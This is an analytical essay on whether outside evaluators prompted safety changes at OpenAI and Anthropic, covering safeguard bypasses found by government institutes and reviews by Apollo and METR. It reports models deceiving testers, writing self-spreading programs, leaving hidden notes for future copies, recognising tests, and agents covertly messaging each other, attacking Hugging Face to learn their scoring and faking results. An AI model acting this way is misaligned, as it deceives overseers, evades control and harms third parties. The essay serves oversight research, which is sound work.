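In July 2025 the American institute, CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's account from that September, its engineers first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then got past those protections in about half its attempts, which would have let an attacker control the user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day, though customers were already using the product. Since the engineers had dismissed the flaws, they would probably have left them unrepaired for some time without CAISI's demonstration.

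The UK institute started earlier, in May 2025. It attacked the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping someone make a biological weapon, and it sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said it responded with engineering fixes, stricter enforcement of its rules and extra training for its classifiers, the smaller models that screen conversations for dangerous content.

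Anthropic credited government testers with prompting a larger change. They had found a way around its classifiers that worked for many kinds of dangerous request, and the company wrote in September 2025 that it had restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

Both companies published these accounts to show that cooperation with governments was working, so they had a reason to be generous to the institutes. Neither published how many dangerous requests got through before and after the fixes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

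Other findings led to partial fixes or to no publicly known fixes. METR's researcher found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, and METR reported that the company had fixed some of them. The UK institute also found weaknesses in Mythos 5, but the public does not know which ones Anthropic fixed before the launch.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo tested whether the model would deceive people when that helped it reach a goal, and found that it did so more than any other model Apollo had studied. The model tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version "either internally or externally".

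Anthropic released a later version on 22 May 2025 and included Apollo's advice in the system card. It attributed most of the behaviour to a fault in the early version, which followed harmful instructions too readily, partly because staff had accidentally left out a set of training examples. Anthropic said its own tests had raised similar concerns about the early version and much weaker ones about later versions.

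The model changed in the direction Apollo wanted, but Apollo may not have caused the change. Anthropic was still training the model, was running similar tests and had its own reasons to restore the missing examples. The system card's evidence that later versions behaved better came from Anthropic. Apollo objected to an unfinished version, so the case can't show whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model on Apollo's advice.

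Apollo tested an early version of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, but the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it would learn little from the results without much more work. Anthropic released the model in February 2026 without advice or a formal verdict from Apollo.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025 Anthropic has published risk reports, in which it argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them. The first report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the company's work.

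For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing. Some were about whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave misbehaviour out of its written reasoning without stopping the misbehaviour. According to the review, Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's objections fell from 17 minor and six significant to nine minor and three significant, although some of the final ones were new.

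This exchange between METR and Anthropic is the best evidence in AI that an evaluator's question taught a developer something about its own practice. Anthropic had already given a mistaken answer in writing, so it would probably have published the mistake if METR had not pressed.

The effect on later training is less encouraging. METR had advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning, and the company suggested steps in that direction for future models. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error had exposed the reasoning of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the code that assigns rewards. The error had also affected Opus 4.6. Anthropic had corrected its report within about two months of METR's first involvement, but it still lacked a reliable way to prevent the error.

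In October 2025 METR warned that Anthropic underestimated how much a model's ability to recognise tests could distort the results. It raised the same concern in March 2026, when it reviewed two successive versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, according to Pulse Augur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

The May 2026 review was more critical. Anthropic had claimed in February that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic based this claim mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

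The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at zero. Five employees at first gave other answers. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

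METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of research, but progress could speed up dramatically without it. If models ran every experiment and people only chose the direction of the research, the danger Anthropic described could still arise.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests showed that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and more finely graded answers. It also recommended using earlier warning signs, such as the efficiency of new algorithms and spending on research.

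The revisions that followed were small. METR sent its list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two reviews, one of the risk report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct its account of the survey. In the second, METR withdrew one significant objection and one minor one but kept its objections to the survey's design and to the argument. When METR published both reviews in May, about three months after the model's release, it still expected the correction but had not yet seen it in the public report.

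METR had agreed that this risk was low, so Anthropic had little reason to withdraw the model. The case shows only that a reviewer can get a developer to count its evidence properly. It is unknown how Anthropic would have responded if METR had rejected that conclusion.

Anthropic later published the kind of evidence METR had recommended. By autumn it was reporting how much its progress had sped up, and the system card for Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models, gave a figure of 1.7 times. But Anthropic had been monitoring the pace of improvement before METR reviewed the February report, so it might have published such figures anyway.

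### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test that included some impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions the agreement covered, such as which models took part, what their reasoning was, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI added one, about whether the design of the test had contributed. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's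 safeguards had worked or what fixes it planned. The period under investigation ended on 13 July, which excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 of free computing for the work. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

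The evidence improved as the investigation grew from two days to six. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen that way could show how the attack proceeded but would over-represent the attackers. METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. To check for further gaps, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

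GPT-5.6 Sol powered the AI agents that did much of the analysis, as well as about 5% of the agents under investigation. In one case, the model failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. METR did not catch the model lying, but could not rule out that it had.

OpenAI then reviewed METR's report. The private version contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. METR revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments, but stood by its conclusions.

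Readers disagreed about the report when it appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One thought the team was far too small and its questions far too narrow. Another said that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could remove text and decide whether to invite the investigators back. A third thought it was much better than having only OpenAI's account. They were judging different things. The investigation gave the public far more reliable facts about the agents, but it had no mandate to make OpenAI safer.

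The documented effects inside OpenAI are modest. The company supplied more data when investigators found gaps, and it drew partly on their work for its own report, which they did not see before publication. It had already shut down the main model, its most drastic step, before they arrived. The investigators could not recommend repairs or check them, so it would be hard to credit them with any later improvement in OpenAI's safeguards.

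About five weeks after publication, OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact and two colleagues, for reasons that are still disputed. METR had also proposed studying other internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example, but as Mowshowitz pointed out, its November agreement with OpenAI covers a single training run instead.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The investigators' report could help a court establish what the agents did, but it is much less useful for judging whether the safeguards were adequate, because the agreement excluded that question.

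### The exercise of August to October 2026

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic was more closely tied to a company promise. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR examined whether Anthropic's progress was accelerating, how much of the acceleration came from using AI in research, and what might slow it down. Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and about 15 interviews with staff, but withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

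Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on its index of test scores about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed, with high uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. It put little weight on informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because they had answered with little thought and faster individual work does not necessarily speed up the whole company.

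Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its August risk report, the company judged that it had not reached this threshold. METR saw both the public and private versions of the report and said that the public one understated the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the threshold.

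METR published its report on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic announced, in an amended prospectus for its share sale, that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an earlier amendment, which said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated 9 November and says that the model had not met the threshold, a judgement the company called uncertain. Anthropic released the model within a week of METR's report.

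The timing suggests METR influenced the announcement, but there are other good explanations. Anthropic already expected to reach the threshold soon. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose a serious risk promptly. METR's most likely effect was to make it harder for Anthropic to keep saying it was below the threshold, since outsiders who had seen its data had publicly doubted that claim.

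Anthropic's redactions still hide most of METR's best evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which is about 100 pages long. This would show the evidence to people with power over the company without giving it to competitors, if Congress kept it confidential.

### The cases side by side

The table separates changes to documents, models, safeguards and organisations' decisions. A dash means there is no clear public record of a change. The last column names whoever has publicly linked the change to the evaluator.

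| Case | Document | Model | Safeguard | Decisions | Who makes the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute, ChatGPT Agent (2025) | – | – | Two flaws repaired in a day | – | OpenAI |
| UK institute, OpenAI's biological safeguards (2025) | – | – | Repairs and more classifier training | – | OpenAI |
| Government testers, Anthropic's classifiers (2025) | – | – | New design | – | Anthropic |
| UK institute, Mythos 5 (2026) | – | – | Unclear | Release went ahead | Nobody |
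| Apollo, early Opus 4 (2025) | Advice in the system card | Less deception in later versions | – | Later version released | Nobody clearly |
| Apollo, Opus 4.6 (2026) | – | – | – | Release without a verdict | Nobody |
| METR, sabotage report (2025) | Sections revised | – | – | Steps suggested for future training | METR |
| METR, monitoring at Anthropic (2026) | – | – | Some repairs | – | METR |
| METR, automated research (May 2026) | One correction expected | – | – | Model already released | METR |
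| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face (2026) | OpenAI's report drew on the findings | Main model already shut down | – | More data shared | METR |
| METR, research speed (autumn 2026) | Threshold declared met | – | – | Next model released | Nobody clearly |

The changes most clearly linked to an evaluator were fixes to safeguards. In those cases, the testers could demonstrate the fault and the company wanted to fix it. Evaluators' arguments about risk led mostly to better documents. Release decisions offer little evidence for or against evaluators' influence, because in several cases the evaluator had not advised against the release or the model had already been released.

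### Did the evaluators cause the changes?

Eight of these eleven cases come from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Both companies invite outside evaluators and write about the results, and companies that do this are probably more willing than others to fix the problems found. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how Google, Meta or xAI would respond, and even weaker evidence about a company that refused all outside testing.

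Selective publication also distorts the record. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's May review altogether but did not use it. Suppose three of ten assessments lead to a repair and the rest change nothing. If the public hears about all three successes but only one of the other seven, evaluators appear to succeed three times in four rather than three in ten. Successes can also go unreported, because companies often repair security faults quietly and evaluators under non-disclosure agreements cannot claim credit. METR's public list of model evaluations does not record what each developer did next.

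A developer's own staff might have made the same repairs. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find ways round its safeguards. It had compared their results with those of its own automated system on its biological weapons classifiers, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. If the comparison is sound, outsiders who search for the same kind of weakness now add less than they used to. Outsiders may still add a good deal where the company isn't looking, as METR did with its question about training.

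The evidence that an evaluator influenced a developer is strongest where the developer had already committed to a different view. OpenAI's engineers had thought the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were harmless, and Anthropic had written that the training pressure was negligible. Both changed their minds after an evaluator produced evidence or asked for it. Where the developer was already moving in the same direction, as with Opus 4 and the research threshold, the evaluator might have caused the change, hastened it or made no difference.

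There is also no comparison group. Safeguards may have improved everywhere since 2025 because models became more dangerous, customers asked more questions and new laws took effect. To separate these causes from the effect of evaluators, researchers would need to know what similar developers did without an evaluator. But only about five companies build the most advanced models, and most have worked with at least one evaluator.

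### Data that would allow a real test

As a first step, AI evaluators could keep a public register that dates each finding, the developer's reply, the repair and the retest. Dangerous details could stay confidential. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, cannot order an airline to change anything, but it publishes its recommendations and records whether the recipients acted on them. OpenAI set a small precedent in 2025, when outsiders including METR reviewed its method for assessing the risks of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. It published the recommendations it had rejected as well as those it had adopted.

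The register would need to show which weaknesses the developer already knew about. Before an assessment began, the developer could deposit a sealed list of known weaknesses and planned repairs with a third party. If the evaluator then reported 20 weaknesses and 12 were on the list, it could be credited with finding at most the other eight, and with speeding up any repairs to the 12 that its report had hastened.

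An experiment inside one company could measure this more directly. Suppose an evaluator reports any serious weaknesses in a developer's safeguards at once and also finds 40 moderate ones. It reports 20 of the 40, chosen at random, and withholds the rest for eight weeks. If the company has by then repaired 15 of the reported weaknesses and six of the others, the reports account for about nine of the 15 repairs. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 100 experiments. The company would have to accept that an outsider was withholding known weaknesses. The experiment could also underestimate the reports' effect, because a redesign they prompted might fix some of the unreported weaknesses.

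The number of repairs developers make does not measure how much harm occurs. METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, and it wants companies to track such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To compare companies or years, researchers would also need the number of agent sessions and a common definition of an incident. Better monitoring would catch more incidents even if agents behaved no worse, so evaluators would also have to plant test incidents and measure what share each company caught.
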